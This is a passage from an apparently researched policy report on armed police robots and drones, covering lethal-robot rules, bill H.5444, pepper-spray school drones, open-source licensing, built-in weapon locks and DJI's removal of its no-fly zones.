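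Manis makes a different argument that depends less on psychology. Officers who are not at the scene may not know enough about it, according to *Council bill aims to permanently disarm NYPD’s robot dogs*. A camera at knee height can miss a child behind a sofa. Requiring an officer at the scene to confirm what the operator sees would help, but it would put that officer back in some danger.

#### Will police keep to emergencies?

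Stanley (2016) mainly feared overuse, arguing in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police* that robots make deadly force easier and less risky for officers and are getting cheaper. Joh warned in Stanford CIS's *Killer robot used by Dallas police opens ethical debate* that "extreme emergencies shouldn't define the scope of more ordinary situations". EFF gives an example from another technology, devices that imitate mobile phone towers and were originally developed for foreign battlefields. Police obtained them in the name of fighting terrorism and later used one to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food.

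In Dixmont, Maine, police went to the house of a man in a mental-health crisis, who shot at their armoured vehicle from a window. They sent in the same type of robot as in Dallas, with the same type of explosive, and the blast made the house collapse, according to Wood. The man survived. He was dangerous, but he was alone in his own home and had killed nobody, unlike the Dallas sniper, who had murdered five people. Police had extended the tactic to a much more common kind of call.

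Supporters can answer that two cases are too few to show a trend. American police kill around a thousand people a year, according to an ACLU article carried by Common Dreams (2022), and in a decade they used a robot to do so once. But in that time few police departments had permission to use robots this way and several cities debated bans, so the low number may partly reflect that opposition. It is weak evidence of what would happen if permission became normal.

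#### Will the robot work?

The ACLU also warned that the signal between operator and robot can degrade or be hacked. Officers with rifles make mistakes too, and some failures only leave the robot standing still. But if a robot gets stuck in a hallway with a live explosive, officers have to approach both the suspect and the bomb. In 2012 the International Association of Chiefs of Police strongly discouraged putting weapons on drones, partly because it doubted that they would work well.

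### Ban, exception or approval

A city's three main choices are to ban deadly force by robots completely, allow it only as a last resort, or let named senior officers approve it. The table applies each to the two known cases, as far as the public facts permit.

| Rule | Dallas | Dixmont | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Forbidden | Forbidden | In a true emergency, a commander must break the rule to save lives |
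| Last-resort exception | Doubtful; depends on whether police could have contained Johnson and waited | Probably forbidden | Police judge their own emergency, usually in a hurry |
| Approval by named officers | Allowed, since the chief approved | Allowed if a senior officer agreed | Settles who decides, but not when killing is justified |

Requiring only approval is the weakest choice. Brown held the highest rank in his department, but he gave almost no guidance with his approval. San Francisco's first version was better because it combined approval by senior officers with a duty to try or rule out other means. A city that allows lethal robots should require both.

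A total ban is easier to enforce, and it suits most police departments because it keeps them from buying weapons and training people for a case like Dallas, which they may never face. If a commander breaks the ban to save a hostage, prosecutors can decline to bring charges, and many states let a defendant argue that breaking the law was necessary to prevent a greater harm. But officers would have to act before knowing whether they will be charged or convicted.

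A large city that finds this unacceptable could write its exception like this: "An officer may use a robot to apply deadly force only if the suspect is about to kill a person who cannot get away, and no other available means would prevent it. The chief of police must approve the use and record the reasons before it begins." The words "who cannot get away" rule out using the robot to protect officers who can retreat, or against a suicidal person who is alone. The city should have outside investigators review every use, since the chief who approved a killing can hardly judge it impartially.

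A police department that armed a Spot would breach Boston Dynamics' terms even if the city allowed it, but those terms would not cover the Dallas robot, which came from another manufacturer. California's governor vetoed AB 2681 partly because it would have ruled out some police uses of force, so a ban that covers police may need more political support than one limited to civilians.

### What the Policing Project and EFF ask for

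The Policing Project's *Police Robots* offers legislators a template framework that covers both ground robots and drones. It recommends a moratorium under which police should not fit a robot with a weapon for use against a person, use a robot in a way reasonably likely to kill or injure someone, or physically threaten anyone with it. The moratorium would also cover less-lethal force. *Police Robots* recommends this because oversight of American police is weak, the law often shields officers from liability, and too little research exists on how robot force affects people.

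A separate rule covers contact that police do not intend as force. A robot should not deliberately touch people or block their way without consent, except to protect them during a search and rescue or keep them away from a hazard. The rule would bar police from using an unarmed robot dog to pen in a crowd.

The moratorium could last until a task force, which should include community advocates, has studied the issue. Its work would include setting standards for accuracy and data security, consulting the people most likely to face such robots, and proposing to remove immunity for officers who injure someone through reckless or negligent use. Removing immunity may do the most to discourage careless use, because a victim could then expect compensation. The framework sets no deadline, so a city council should write one into the moratorium and provide that the ban continues if the task force never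 reports. Otherwise, police could treat the end of the study as permission.

EFF wants a ban instead of a pause. In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, Guariglia (2026) argues that a rule should cover both drones and robots, forbid them from causing any bodily harm, and stop cities and states from buying armed machines. His examples include harm from rubber bullets, pepper spray, Tasers and "kinetic strikes", in which the machine itself hits someone.

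The purchasing ban is useful because a city can check its invoices, whereas it may never learn how police used a robot. But it works only alongside a ban on use. It would not have prevented the Dallas killing by itself, because the police there bought an unarmed robot and armed it eight years later.

Atlanta is considering such a purchasing ban. Council member Liliana Bakhtiari's H.A.L.T. (Human Authority over Lethal Technology) Act would stop the city from buying or accepting weaponized AI systems and autonomous weapons, according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026). The act rightly covers accepting weapons as well as buying them, because police also receive equipment as gifts or from the armed forces. But its limit to AI and autonomous weapons could exclude the most relevant case, a robot like the one in Dallas, which a person steered by remote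 control without AI.

| Rule or proposal | Ground robots | Drones | Less-lethal force | Buying armed machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's policy since December 2022 | Covered | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York City, Int. 2240 | Covered | Covered | Mostly not | Not covered |
| New York City, Int. 871 | Covered | Not covered | Covered if likely to injure | Not covered |
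| Atlanta, H.A.L.T. Act | Only AI or autonomous weapons | Only AI or autonomous weapons | Probably covered | Covered |
| Massachusetts, H.5444 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Only for permitted uses |

### H.5444's clauses for police

H.5444 comes closest to what EFF wants, although it exempts some police uses. Clause (e) lets state and local police possess or operate a robot with "a weapon or disrupter technology" to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and for related testing and training. It does not list force against a person, so a police commander who repeated the Dallas operation in Massachusetts would break the general weapons ban and, if convicted, face at least 18 months in custody. The commander could still argue necessity or the defence of others.

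#### Destroying property

The permission to destroy property is probably meant to let police break open a door or disable a vehicle when someone's life is at risk, but it does not require the building to be empty. In the Dixmont case, officers could have said that their target was the house and that the man created the imminent threat by shooting. A court might reject that argument if the officers plainly meant to hurt him, but officers who intend only to open a wall could still bring it down on someone.

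The bill also does not specify who must be in danger. If a suicidal man is alone in his house, police could cite the threat to his own life to justify blowing in his door. It would help to add "to a person other than the one the police are trying to reach" after the mention of the threat, and "only if the destruction is unlikely to injure anyone" at the end. The first addition may be too strict where a quick entry could save the man's life, so a drafter could keep only the second.

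#### The mistake in the training clause

Clause (e)(iii) permits testing and training for "the uses permitted by clauses (ii) and (iii)", so it refers to itself and leaves out clause (i), bomb disposal. The numbers would make sense if an earlier draft had another item at the top of the list and nobody corrected the references after removing it.

Read literally, the bill lets a bomb squad use its robot on a suspicious suitcase but not practise on a dummy one. Such practice could be a crime, depending partly on whether a disrupter counts as a weapon, which the bill leaves open. Most judges would see the mistake and read the clause in the officers' favour. But bomb squads train far more often than they meet real bombs, and their lawyers would be right to worry because the law carries an 18-month minimum sentence. The Senate can fix the mistake by changing the reference to "clauses (i) and (ii)".

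#### Warrants

Under clause (f), police need a warrant to send an armed robot onto private property, or to follow someone with it, whenever an officer doing the same would need one. This stops police from arguing that the warrant rules for officers don't apply to robots, but otherwise adds little to existing law. The Policing Project's own search rule follows an earlier Massachusetts bill, but the group warns that applying the same rules to robots and officers may not be enough when robots can do things officers cannot, such as flying over a house.

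Clause (f) also applies only to robots with a weapon or disrupter. Only the constitution and other laws would limit unarmed robots with cameras, which are much more likely to be used to spy on someone. The ACLU of Massachusetts described an earlier version as requiring a warrant whenever "a robot enters private property", except in emergencies. Deleting the words on weapons from clause (f) would restore that protection.

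The end of the clause is more dangerously ambiguous. It provides that police "may deploy" an armed robot without a warrant wherever an officer could enter or conduct surveillance without one. A police lawyer could read this as a new permission for armed robots to patrol a public square, where nobody needs a warrant. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would make the short list in clause (e) nearly pointless. Adding one sentence would remove the ambiguity: "Nothing in this subsection permits a use that subsection (e) does not permit."

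#### Reports

Every quarter, police must report each use of such a robot to the state's public safety office. Each report must give the date and time, the target and objective, whether the robot was armed, the permitted reason and whether police had a warrant. The office publishes the information by 31 March each year. If police used a robot to blow in a door in January 2027, it might not appear online until March 2028, but the reports are public records, so a journalist could request them sooner.

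The list does not require police to report whether anyone was hurt, what they damaged, who approved the use or what else they tried, which are the things residents would most want to know. The heading for the "permitted reason" also leaves no obvious place to record a use that the law did not permit. Adding these items would take little work because such uses are rare. Police should report any use that injures a person to the public safety office and the local prosecutor within two days.

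#### Threats and restraint by unarmed robots

Clause (c), which bans using a robot to threaten a crime or to harass or restrain someone, applies to police even when the robot is unarmed. An officer who used a robot to pin a suspect to the ground would commit an offence. But an officer who threatens lawful force is not threatening a crime, so police could still use a robot to frighten someone into surrendering. The Policing Project's ban on physical threats would prohibit that.

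The ban on restraint, however, has no exception for rescue. A robot that holds an injured person still while firefighters cut open a car might violate the ban, even though nobody would want to punish the operator. The Policing Project's exceptions for rescue and hazards would solve this, and the Senate could add them without weakening the ban on force.

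## Decide on drones that spray, shock or ram people

Less-lethal force is meant to hurt, stop or drive off a person without killing them, for example with pepper spray, electric shock or rubber bullets. Many rules don't restrict it, including San Francisco's ban on deadly force by robots and North Dakota's law on police drones. Drones and robots that use less-lethal force are also harder to argue against than a robot with a bomb, because sellers can present them as a way to avoid shooting anyone. Two American companies have made this argument to schools, and parents may feel that anything is better than waiting for the police.

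### Axon's shock drone

On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop drones armed with Tasers, its electric-shock weapons. Barrett reported in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (2022) that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, wanted to "make this technology a reality" and start a public discussion about putting it in schools. Axon proposed placing the drones in schools and other public places in advance, and using AI to monitor live camera feeds for an attack.

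Axon had an AI ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. According to The Markup (2023), the board had spent more than a year considering a much narrower idea, in which police would fly a shock drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. That idea never involved mass shootings. A few weeks before the announcement, the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of it.

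Nine members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected that constant surveillance would harm communities of colour and others whom police already watch too closely, and that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. They also wrote that the drone had "no realistic chance of solving the mass shooting problem". No test results supported this prediction, but Axon had published only a concept video.

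Axon paused the project and said it had meant to "initiate a conversation", according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). Fronteras Desk reported in *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* that Smith regretted that ethics board members had left before the company could address their technical questions. In 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small drones for soldiers and police. The purchase gave Axon more of the skills to build a shock drone, though it doesn't prove that the company revived the project.

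### Campus Guardian Angel's drones and pilots

Campus Guardian Angel, a system from the Austin company Mithril Defense, has progressed further. Its drones are about the size of a pizza and are stored in boxes of three inside the school. When a teacher presses a panic button, pilots in Austin fly them through the building using the drones' cameras. Chief executive Justin Marston told Central Florida Public Media (2025) that the pilots first sound a siren and order the attacker to drop the gun and lie down, then use pepper spray if that fails. As a last step, they fly a drone into the attacker at 60 mph (97 km/h), according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026). The Washington Times (2025) also listed flash-bang grenades, which stun people with noise and light.

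Marston aims to reach the attacker within 15 seconds and "degrade or incapacitate" them within 60, according to News4JAX's *Florida approves $564K for school‑safety drone program; state spending tops $1M* (2026). The team includes emergency dispatchers, former police SWAT members and five pilots from competitive drone racing, according to Blad's *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (2026).

The company's rules let only a school district officer with police powers authorize force, according to The Washington Times. This safeguard is sensible, but it seems hard to apply everywhere. Matt Dubnik, a Georgia legislator who supports the drones, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they could protect schools with no police officer on campus, and that the state would test them in some of those schools. An officer elsewhere in the district would have to answer a call, understand a video feed and approve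 the pepper spray within seconds. If the officer didn't answer, the pilots would have to wait or break the rule.

### The 2026 pilots and who paid for them

Florida's legislature provided $557,000 in 2025 for drones at three high schools and another $564,500 in 2026. Deltona High School, near Orlando, was the first to install them. The other two schools are in Tallahassee and near Fort Lauderdale. Deltona has 13 boxes in places such as the cafeteria, the gym and the auditorium, and the company did not try to protect the whole school, according to WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*. Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026) reported that the remote pilots could launch drones there by mid-October 2026.

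Georgia set aside $550,000 to test the drones in five schools. The state named the schools in May, while they were still deciding whether to take part, and one, Forsyth Central High School, declined, according to The Current (2026). Its district then denied reports that it had approved a pilot, according to WGTJ's *Forsyth Central has no plans to pilot a new school safety program*. The trial is due to run to the end of the school year, after which the legislature will decide whether to expand it, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia high schools to test 'less-lethal' drones to confront active shooters*. A charter school in Colorado is paying for its own drones. In May, the U.S. House Appropriations Committee recommended letting schools spend some federal safety grants on American-made "non-lethal drone systems".

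Marston himself requested Florida's first payment through a Florida Senate form, the *Local Funding Initiative Request* (2025). The form describes a programme to stop school shooters but mentions neither pepper spray nor ramming. It budgets $25,000 for "core functionality improvements required to attain success in showing benefits", so the state was paying to finish the product as well as to test it. Another $36,000 was for "market research and business development teams" to assess whether the pilot worked. These teams are a poor choice of evaluator because their job is to win business. According to the form, the company was unlikely to ask for money in later years, but the state doubled its spending a year later.

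The price is uncertain too. Marguerite Roza, who studies education finance at Georgetown University, used figures The Washington Times gave her to estimate that the system costs about $20 per student a year, compared with $220 for a full-time security officer. Florida's first grant averages about $186,000 per school. If Deltona received an equal share, it got roughly $109 for each of its 1,700 students, for drones in only part of the building. Some of that money bought equipment that will last several years, so later years should cost less. But Marston quoted Blad a lease price of about 50 cents per square foot a year, which would be $100,000 for a school of 200,000 square feet (18,600 square metres).

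### What a demonstration with a mannequin can show

No one has used these drones in a real shooting. The public evidence is mostly demonstrations, such as one in Jacksonville in July 2026 in which a drone struck a dummy. In January the company's drones searched a high school in Boerne, Texas, room by room for a target, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

A demonstration like this can show that the drones leave their boxes, that a pilot can steer one down a corridor and that it can hit something the size of a person. It can also show how long each step takes. But the pilots in Jacksonville were on site, so the demonstration did not test the connection to Austin that a real school would depend on.

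Demonstrations on mannequins don't show whether pain would make a person stop shooting, or how the drone would perform against someone who fires at it or hides among students. If pilots know that the only figure in the corridor is the target, the demonstration also can't test whether they would mistake a bystander or plain-clothes officer for the shooter, which is one of the critics' main fears. The company also chooses which demonstrations the public sees.

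Marston says that work with the FBI and others has been "very positive" but that he wants a larger study in a peer-reviewed journal, as Von Quednow reported in *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting*. He has applied for grants to pay for it. The company is also working with the University of Florida to study how much sooner drones would reach a shooter than officers would. That study would test the claim about speed, but not whether the drone then stops the shooter or hits the right person.

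A better trial would use actors and harmless training rounds in a building the pilots had never seen. Some runs would be false alarms, and in others a teacher would have taken the gun from the attacker. An independent team would record every wrong target, failed launch and blocked door, and would repeat the runs with officers alone for comparison. The trial would show how often the pilots make mistakes, but not how someone who expects to die would react to pepper gel.

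The school pilots can't fill the gap, because a shooting is unlikely to happen at any of them. The United States has about 100,000 public schools, so even with 50 shootings a year, the chance of one at any of the nine pilot schools within a year is below half a percent. A year without a shooting at Deltona would therefore not show that the drones work. Florida plans to count violent incidents, measure response times and ask people whether they feel safer, but a fall in violent incidents would mostly mean fewer fights, which the company says its drones would not break up.

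### What the law allows

Marston told DroneLife (2025) that federal law permits non-lethal weapons on drones. He is probably right about pepper spray, which section 363, the federal ban on armed drones, may not cover. His claim is more doubtful for flash-bangs, which resemble the bombs and fireworks that the FAA counts as dangerous weapons. The FAA generally does not regulate indoor flight, so a drone that stays inside would avoid the question, but one that breaks a window and crosses a courtyard has flown outdoors.

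State law is the bigger problem. The Florida Senate's *Prohibited possession, alteration, or operation of unmanned aircraft or unmanned aircraft system* (2025) bans drones with an attached weapon, makes violations a felony, and has no exemption for police or schools. The Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) defines a weapon to include any "chemical weapon or device" except a small self-defence spray, which must hold no more than two ounces and be "designed to be carried on or about the person". A canister on a drone hardly fits that description, so Florida may have paid for a system that its own criminal law forbids.

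The company can argue that the definition ends with "or other deadly weapon", which suggests that everything on the list has to be deadly, and pepper gel rarely is. It can also argue that legislators who voted for the money surely didn't want to make the pilots criminals. These arguments would probably persuade a prosecutor. But a budget line doesn't normally change a criminal law, and an injured student's lawyer would certainly point that out. The definition doesn't name electric weapons, so Axon's shock drone might have been easier to defend in Florida than pepper gel.

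Legislators who want such a trial should permit it openly. An exemption could read: "Until 30 June 2028, a school district may use a drone that sprays an irritant on a person who is shooting or about to shoot someone, if the county sheriff has approved the district's written plan." The exemption would expire unless legislators renewed it.

Representative Rick Becker's original bill in North Dakota would have kept all weapons off police drones, but it was amended before it passed in 2015 to ban only lethal ones. Police drones could still carry tear gas, rubber bullets, beanbags, pepper spray and Tasers, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *North Dakota Legalizes Armed Police Drones* (2015). The word "legalizes" is a little misleading, since police in a state with no rule have at least as much freedom. Becker tried again in 2017 to extend the ban to "include the less lethal", according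 to minutes from the North Dakota Legislature (2017). At that hearing, a speaker used the protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline to argue that officers on the ground should decide when to use these weapons, because a drone "takes away the human interaction".

In 2019 Becker suggested striking out the word "lethal", according to the North Dakota Legislature's *2019 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2019). The current law, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Prohibited use* (2026), still contains the word. It may be hard to persuade a legislature that has banned only the worst weapons to take up the others later.

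Since 2023, Illinois has banned its police from putting any weapon on a drone, lethal or not. Courts therefore don't have to decide whether a rubber bullet is lethal, which depends on the distance and where it hits. The ban also rules out uses many people would accept, such as spraying a gunman who is holding hostages.

The table sets out how these laws, and the Massachusetts bill H.5444, would probably apply.

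| Law | Police drone with pepper spray | School contractor's drone with pepper spray | Drone without a weapon that rams someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | Not forbidden | Not covered | Not covered, unless the drone itself counts as a lethal weapon |
| Illinois | Forbidden | Not covered by the police rule; the bill SB3930 would forbid it | Doubtful |
| Florida | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Not covered, because nothing is attached |
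| Massachusetts, H.5444 | Forbidden against people | Forbidden without a waiver | Not covered by the weapons ban |

Almost none of these rules cover ramming. A rule that forbids using a drone "in a way likely to injure a person" would cover it regardless of what the drone carries, and both the Policing Project and EFF want police rules to be that broad.

### Private security firms

The pilots in Austin work for a private company. City policies such as San Francisco's and state laws such as North Dakota's bind police departments, so a company can use drones in ways the local police may not. If a council bans less-lethal police drones but lets a contractor fly them, people can still be sprayed. The simplest remedy is to extend the ban to "any person acting under a contract with the city or a school district".

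Private guards generally have little more legal power than other citizens. They may defend themselves and others, and they usually act for the owner of a building. That probably justifies spraying someone who is shooting children, but it would not justify spraying a trespasser who is walking away. A guard who did that could be charged with assault.

States license security guards and set their training, but a pilot in Texas who sprays a student in Florida by drone is working in both states. A contract should require the pilots to meet the licensing rules of the school's state and to accept lawsuits in its courts. It should also give investigators the video and the pilots' radio traffic, which would otherwise stay on a company's computers in another state.

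News4JAX reports that Mithril's pilots also guard other buildings. An office or warehouse has no school board to question the use of drones, and trespassers are far more common there than mass shooters. Only a state law that covers private persons, like H.5444 or Illinois's SB3930, would apply to those customers.

### Whether the drones would save lives

Speed is the best argument for these drones. Marston says that most school shootings are over within two minutes, while police take five to eight minutes to arrive. If both figures are right, even a good police response usually comes too late. But his 15 seconds start with the alarm, after somebody has recognized the danger and pressed a button. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that attackers move quickly and that several teachers often press their buttons at once, which makes it hard to tell where the attacker is.

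A more basic problem is that the drones can't open closed doors, although they can break some windows, and schools teach staff to lock doors during an attack. At Uvalde, which inspired the project, the gunman was inside a classroom while police waited outside for more than an hour. Marston responds that officers can open a door and send a drone in ahead of them. That could protect the officers, but the drones would have to wait for them and lose the advantage of arriving first.

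The claim that the drones are a humane alternative depends on whether they replace armed police. Marston told the Dallas Observer that they are "less militarizing than having police officers carrying guns everywhere." But he also says that schools with drones will still need police officers, and Deltona keeps its armed deputy alongside the drones. The drones might still prevent a death if an attacker surrendered to one before the deputy arrived, but a drone could also distract an attacker just long enough for the deputy to shoot.

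Ramming is not reliably non-lethal either. The drones weigh 4 to 6 pounds (1.8 to 2.7 kg), according to The Washington Times. At 60 mph, one carries about 650 to 980 joules of energy, roughly six to eight times as much as a 90 mph baseball. Much of that energy would go into breaking the drone's plastic, and a pilot may not reach full speed indoors. Even so, a blow to a child's head could be fatal.

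The most serious objection is therefore the risk to bystanders. Curtis Lavarello of the School Safety Advocacy Council, a consultancy, fears that a pilot might mistake a fleeing student or an arriving officer for the attacker. That risk is greater in Florida, where many schools, including Deltona, also have "guardians", armed staff or guards who may not wear a police uniform. Kenneth Trump, president of National School Safety and Security Services, adds that pepper spray drifts and could harm students with breathing problems. EFF points out that an attacker who shoots at a drone may hit the people behind it.

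Supporters can reply that an attacker firing into a crowd is a greater danger to bystanders than pepper gel. That is surely right during a real massacre, but it doesn't apply to false alarms, which are much more common. For a school, how often pilots would spray somebody by mistake may matter more than how well the drones work against a gunman.

Overuse is harder to judge because the drones have been used so little. Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they would not break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if a student pulled a knife. That is defensible because a knife can kill, but it already goes beyond the mass shootings that legislators funded the drones to stop. A school that has paid for drones and never needed them will also feel some pressure to find a use for them.

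Smith and Marston have both compared their drones to fire sprinklers, but a sprinkler doesn't have to choose whom to spray, and it harms almost nobody if it goes off by mistake. The comparison may persuade people anyway, which worries EFF, because a public used to armed drones in schools may accept them more easily elsewhere. There is no evidence yet that this happens, but a company that has installed thousands of drones in schools would have good reason to offer them to police departments and shopping centres.

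A school could avoid most of these risks by trying the drones without pepper spray and forbidding ramming. The drones would still have their cameras, lights, sirens and loudspeakers. Trevor Autrey, the deputy at Deltona, told WTXL that the drones would give him "eyes and ears" and help him reach the attacker sooner, and mentioned distraction last. An unarmed drone can do all three. If the drones found attackers quickly and rarely misidentified anyone, a board could then consider adding a weapon.

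### Questions to settle before a purchase

A school board or city council should get written answers to these questions before it signs. Some of the questions are based on Trump's longer list for school boards.

- Does state law allow it? The opinion should come from the state attorney general, because the seller's lawyers have an interest in the answer.
- Who may order pepper spray or ramming, and who decides if that person doesn't answer? The board should watch a drill in which the officer is out of reach.
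- Which events justify force? The contract should name them, and say whether a knife, a fight or a trespasser counts.
- How often have the pilots chosen the wrong person in independent tests, including the runs that went badly?
- Which rooms can the drones not reach, and at what hours is nobody on duty? In July 2026 the pilots worked only during school hours, which leaves out most evening games.
- Who pays if a drone injures a student? The Washington Times described insurance of up to $5 million for each injury to a bystander from a flash-bang or pepper round, but did not mention ramming.
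- When do the cameras record, and who may see the video?
- What will the system cost once the state grant ends, and what would the same money buy in counselling, supervision or better locks?
- What result would make the board cancel? Without an answer in advance, a year in which nothing happens will look like a reason to renew.

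## Test the rules against modified and home-built robots

Pledges and sales contracts may bind nobody when someone arms a robot at home, because that person may have bought it second-hand, altered it or built it from drawings on the internet. Any safeguard the manufacturer installed may also no longer work. A school board that wants drones, by contrast, can question the company that makes them and write its conditions into a contract.

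### Software that anyone may use

Open Robotics signed the 2022 letter although its main product is free software. It developed ROS, the Robot Operating System, which passes data between a robot's sensors, motors and programs, and Gazebo, a robot simulator. It releases the software under permissive licences, which let anyone use, change and pass on software for any purpose, usually on condition that they keep the copyright notice. In its statement about the letter, Open Robotics admitted that these licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to keep the software out of armed robots.

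Open Robotics could have chosen a stricter licence for later versions. But anyone who disliked the new terms could have kept developing the last free version, and the many companies and universities that rely on ROS would have had good reason to join them.

A weapons clause would also have disqualified ROS as open-source software. The Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit that approves licences, publishes a ten-point definition of open source that most of the software industry accepts. Under the sixth point, a licence can't restrict use in "a specific field of endeavor", such as weapons, and under the fifth it can't discriminate against persons or groups, such as armies or police.

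Software licences that allow any use have a practical justification. A robot can run hundreds of software packages by different authors. If one author banned weapons, another animal testing and a third oil drilling, a company that inspects pipelines would need a lawyer to find out whether it could use its robot. Allowing any use avoids this problem, but it means that programmers who object to armed robots have to let people build them with their work.

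Some programmers do not accept that trade-off and use "ethical" licences instead. The Hippocratic License, which Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote in 2019, permits use only by those who respect human rights, and a later version offers optional clauses against military and police uses. Responsible AI Licenses, which developers mostly attach to AI models, list forbidden uses. Some earlier attempts were too vague to enforce, such as a well-known licence from the early 2000s that requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil".

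An ethical licence, unlike a sales contract, could let a software author sue a home builder who copied the program and never signed anything. In 2008 a US appeals court held, in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence may infringe copyright. But the author would first have to find the builder, and the builder could switch to one of the many programs without ethical conditions.

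Few projects use these licences. McDuff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, counted about 40,000 software and model repositories with responsible AI licences at the end of 2023, including a robotics platform called GRID. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, reported about 420 million projects that year. The comparison is rough because many GitHub projects are abandoned or have no licence at all. Still, a builder who wants software without a weapons clause can easily find it.

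Open Robotics promised to withhold its "technical expertise or labor" from people who arm robots. A company can keep that promise whatever its licence allows, and a builder with an unusual problem may struggle without the help. The developers of ArduPilot, a free autopilot for drones, have a similar rule against knowingly supporting weaponization. 404 Media reported that Ukraine used ArduPilot in its June 2025 drone attack on Russian bomber bases. The attack broke no licence term, and it could have happened even if the developers had fully followed their own rule.

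### Designs that anyone may build

Researchers publish robot designs so that others can repeat and improve their work. *Stanford Doggo* (Kau et al., 2019) describes a jumping quadruped that people can build with hand tools for less than $3,000. *Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (Chi et al., 2025) describes a humanoid whose parts cost less than $5,000 because its gearboxes and body are 3D-printed. ToddlerBot (Shi et al., 2025), a much smaller humanoid, costs under $6,000. *Agilicious* (Foehn et al., 2022) provides the hardware and software for a fast four-rotor research drone. All four robots are unarmed and meant for research and teaching.

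The prices cover parts but not the builder's time, tools or mistakes. Unitree's finished Go2 quadruped and R1 humanoid cost about as much as these parts alone, so building a walking robot at home saves no money. Home building mainly attracts people who enjoy it, but it could also attract those who want to avoid a seller's terms and records. It would become more attractive if import limits made cheap finished robots scarce. By contrast, hobbyists have built their own drones for years.

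A weapons clause in a hardware licence would be even weaker than one in a software licence. American copyright protects a machine's drawings but generally does not stop people from building the machine. A designer could perhaps sue someone who republished the drawings without permission, but probably not someone who followed them and then armed the robot. A patent would give the designer more control, but researchers who want others to copy their robot rarely apply for one.

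Restricting robot designs would be a mistake, because the drawings of a robot's leg are the same whether the robot will carry a camera or a gun, and restrictions would hurt students more than criminals. A ban on finished armed robots applies wherever the design came from. Massachusetts bill H.5444 would forbid manufacturing and possessing one, so it would cover a home-built quadruped with a rifle as well as an armed Spot.

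### Locks inside the robot

The six signatories of the 2022 letter promised to explore technical features that could reduce the risk of weaponization. Four years later, none appears to have announced a feature that stops its robots from carrying weapons, or published a finding that no such feature would work. They may have done research and kept it secret. The Massachusetts ban, which would require a waiver for tests of such features, is not yet law, so it doesn't explain the lack of published results.

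#### Detecting a weapon

A walking robot must estimate how much weight it is carrying to keep its balance, so it could detect an unexpected load. But weight alone doesn't distinguish a rifle from a gas sensor. Motion sensors might detect a gun's recoil, but only after someone had fired it. A camera with image-recognition software could look for guns directly, but it would sometimes mistake a drill or a film prop for one.

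A stricter lock would let the robot work only with equipment its manufacturer had approved. The robot would not need to recognize weapons, but a university could no longer attach a sensor a student had just built. The lock would also let the manufacturer charge other companies for approval or keep rivals' payloads off its robots. A regulator that required such a lock would also need to require manufacturers to give other companies fair access.

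Designers must also decide what the robot should do when it detects what seems to be a weapon. If it stops, a false alarm could strand it in a collapsed building beside a survivor. If it reports the owner to the manufacturer, it becomes a surveillance device in a private workshop. A warning on the operator's screen is the least harmful response, but it would only influence people who didn't know they were breaking a rule. Manufacturers should test these options on realistic loads and publish how often the robot misses a weapon and how often it stops for a harmless tool.

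#### Switching a robot off from a distance

Remote deactivation relies on human judgement. The manufacturer learns of an armed robot, perhaps from a video, and sends a command to disable it. Boston Dynamics said in 2021 that it could not do this to Spot. The command only reaches robots connected to a network, and a wrong decision could disable an innocent owner's robot. At a minimum, the owner should get a reason and a quick way to appeal.

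A switch like this is also dangerous because whoever gains control of it can stop every robot of that model at once. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), which also covers robots, quotes a warning from American security agencies that hostile actors could use data from foreign-made robots "to remotely commandeer the robots". If an American legislator asked Unitree for a remote switch, the result would be very close to what these agencies want to keep out of the country. A lock that works inside the robot, without outside commands, avoids this problem but brings back the difficulty of recognizing a weapon.

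Owners of phones, games consoles and printers have regularly got around the manufacturers' locks, and some robot owners will do the same. A lock is therefore most useful against people who act on impulse or don't know the rules.

### How DJI gave up its flight limits

The best-known lock on a civilian robot is the system DJI introduced in 2013 to keep its drones out of restricted areas, such as the airspace around airports, prisons and government buildings. It used satellite positioning, and no law required it. According to DJI, from 13 January 2025 the company turned its no-fly zones in the United States into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the pilot sees an alert but can fly on. It had begun the same change in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier, and it extended the change to all remaining countries from 17 November 2025 (DJI, 2025).

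DJI gave two main reasons for removing its no-fly zones. The first was that aviation authorities hold the pilot responsible for a flight, and in more than a decade none of them had made such limits compulsory. An FAA spokesperson confirmed that the agency "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers", according to PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025). The second was that a pilot could get the FAA's approval to fly near an airport within moments and still have to wait for someone at DJI to review a separate request. DJI said this also held up public safety agencies doing "lifesaving work".

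DJI now says the system was always an educational tool and never an enforcement tool. That is hard to accept, since preventing a drone from taking off until DJI unlocks it is a form of enforcement. DJI's complaint about the burden on honest users is more convincing. The company also says that the earlier change in Europe brought no evidence of increased risk, but it has an interest in that conclusion and published no figures with it.

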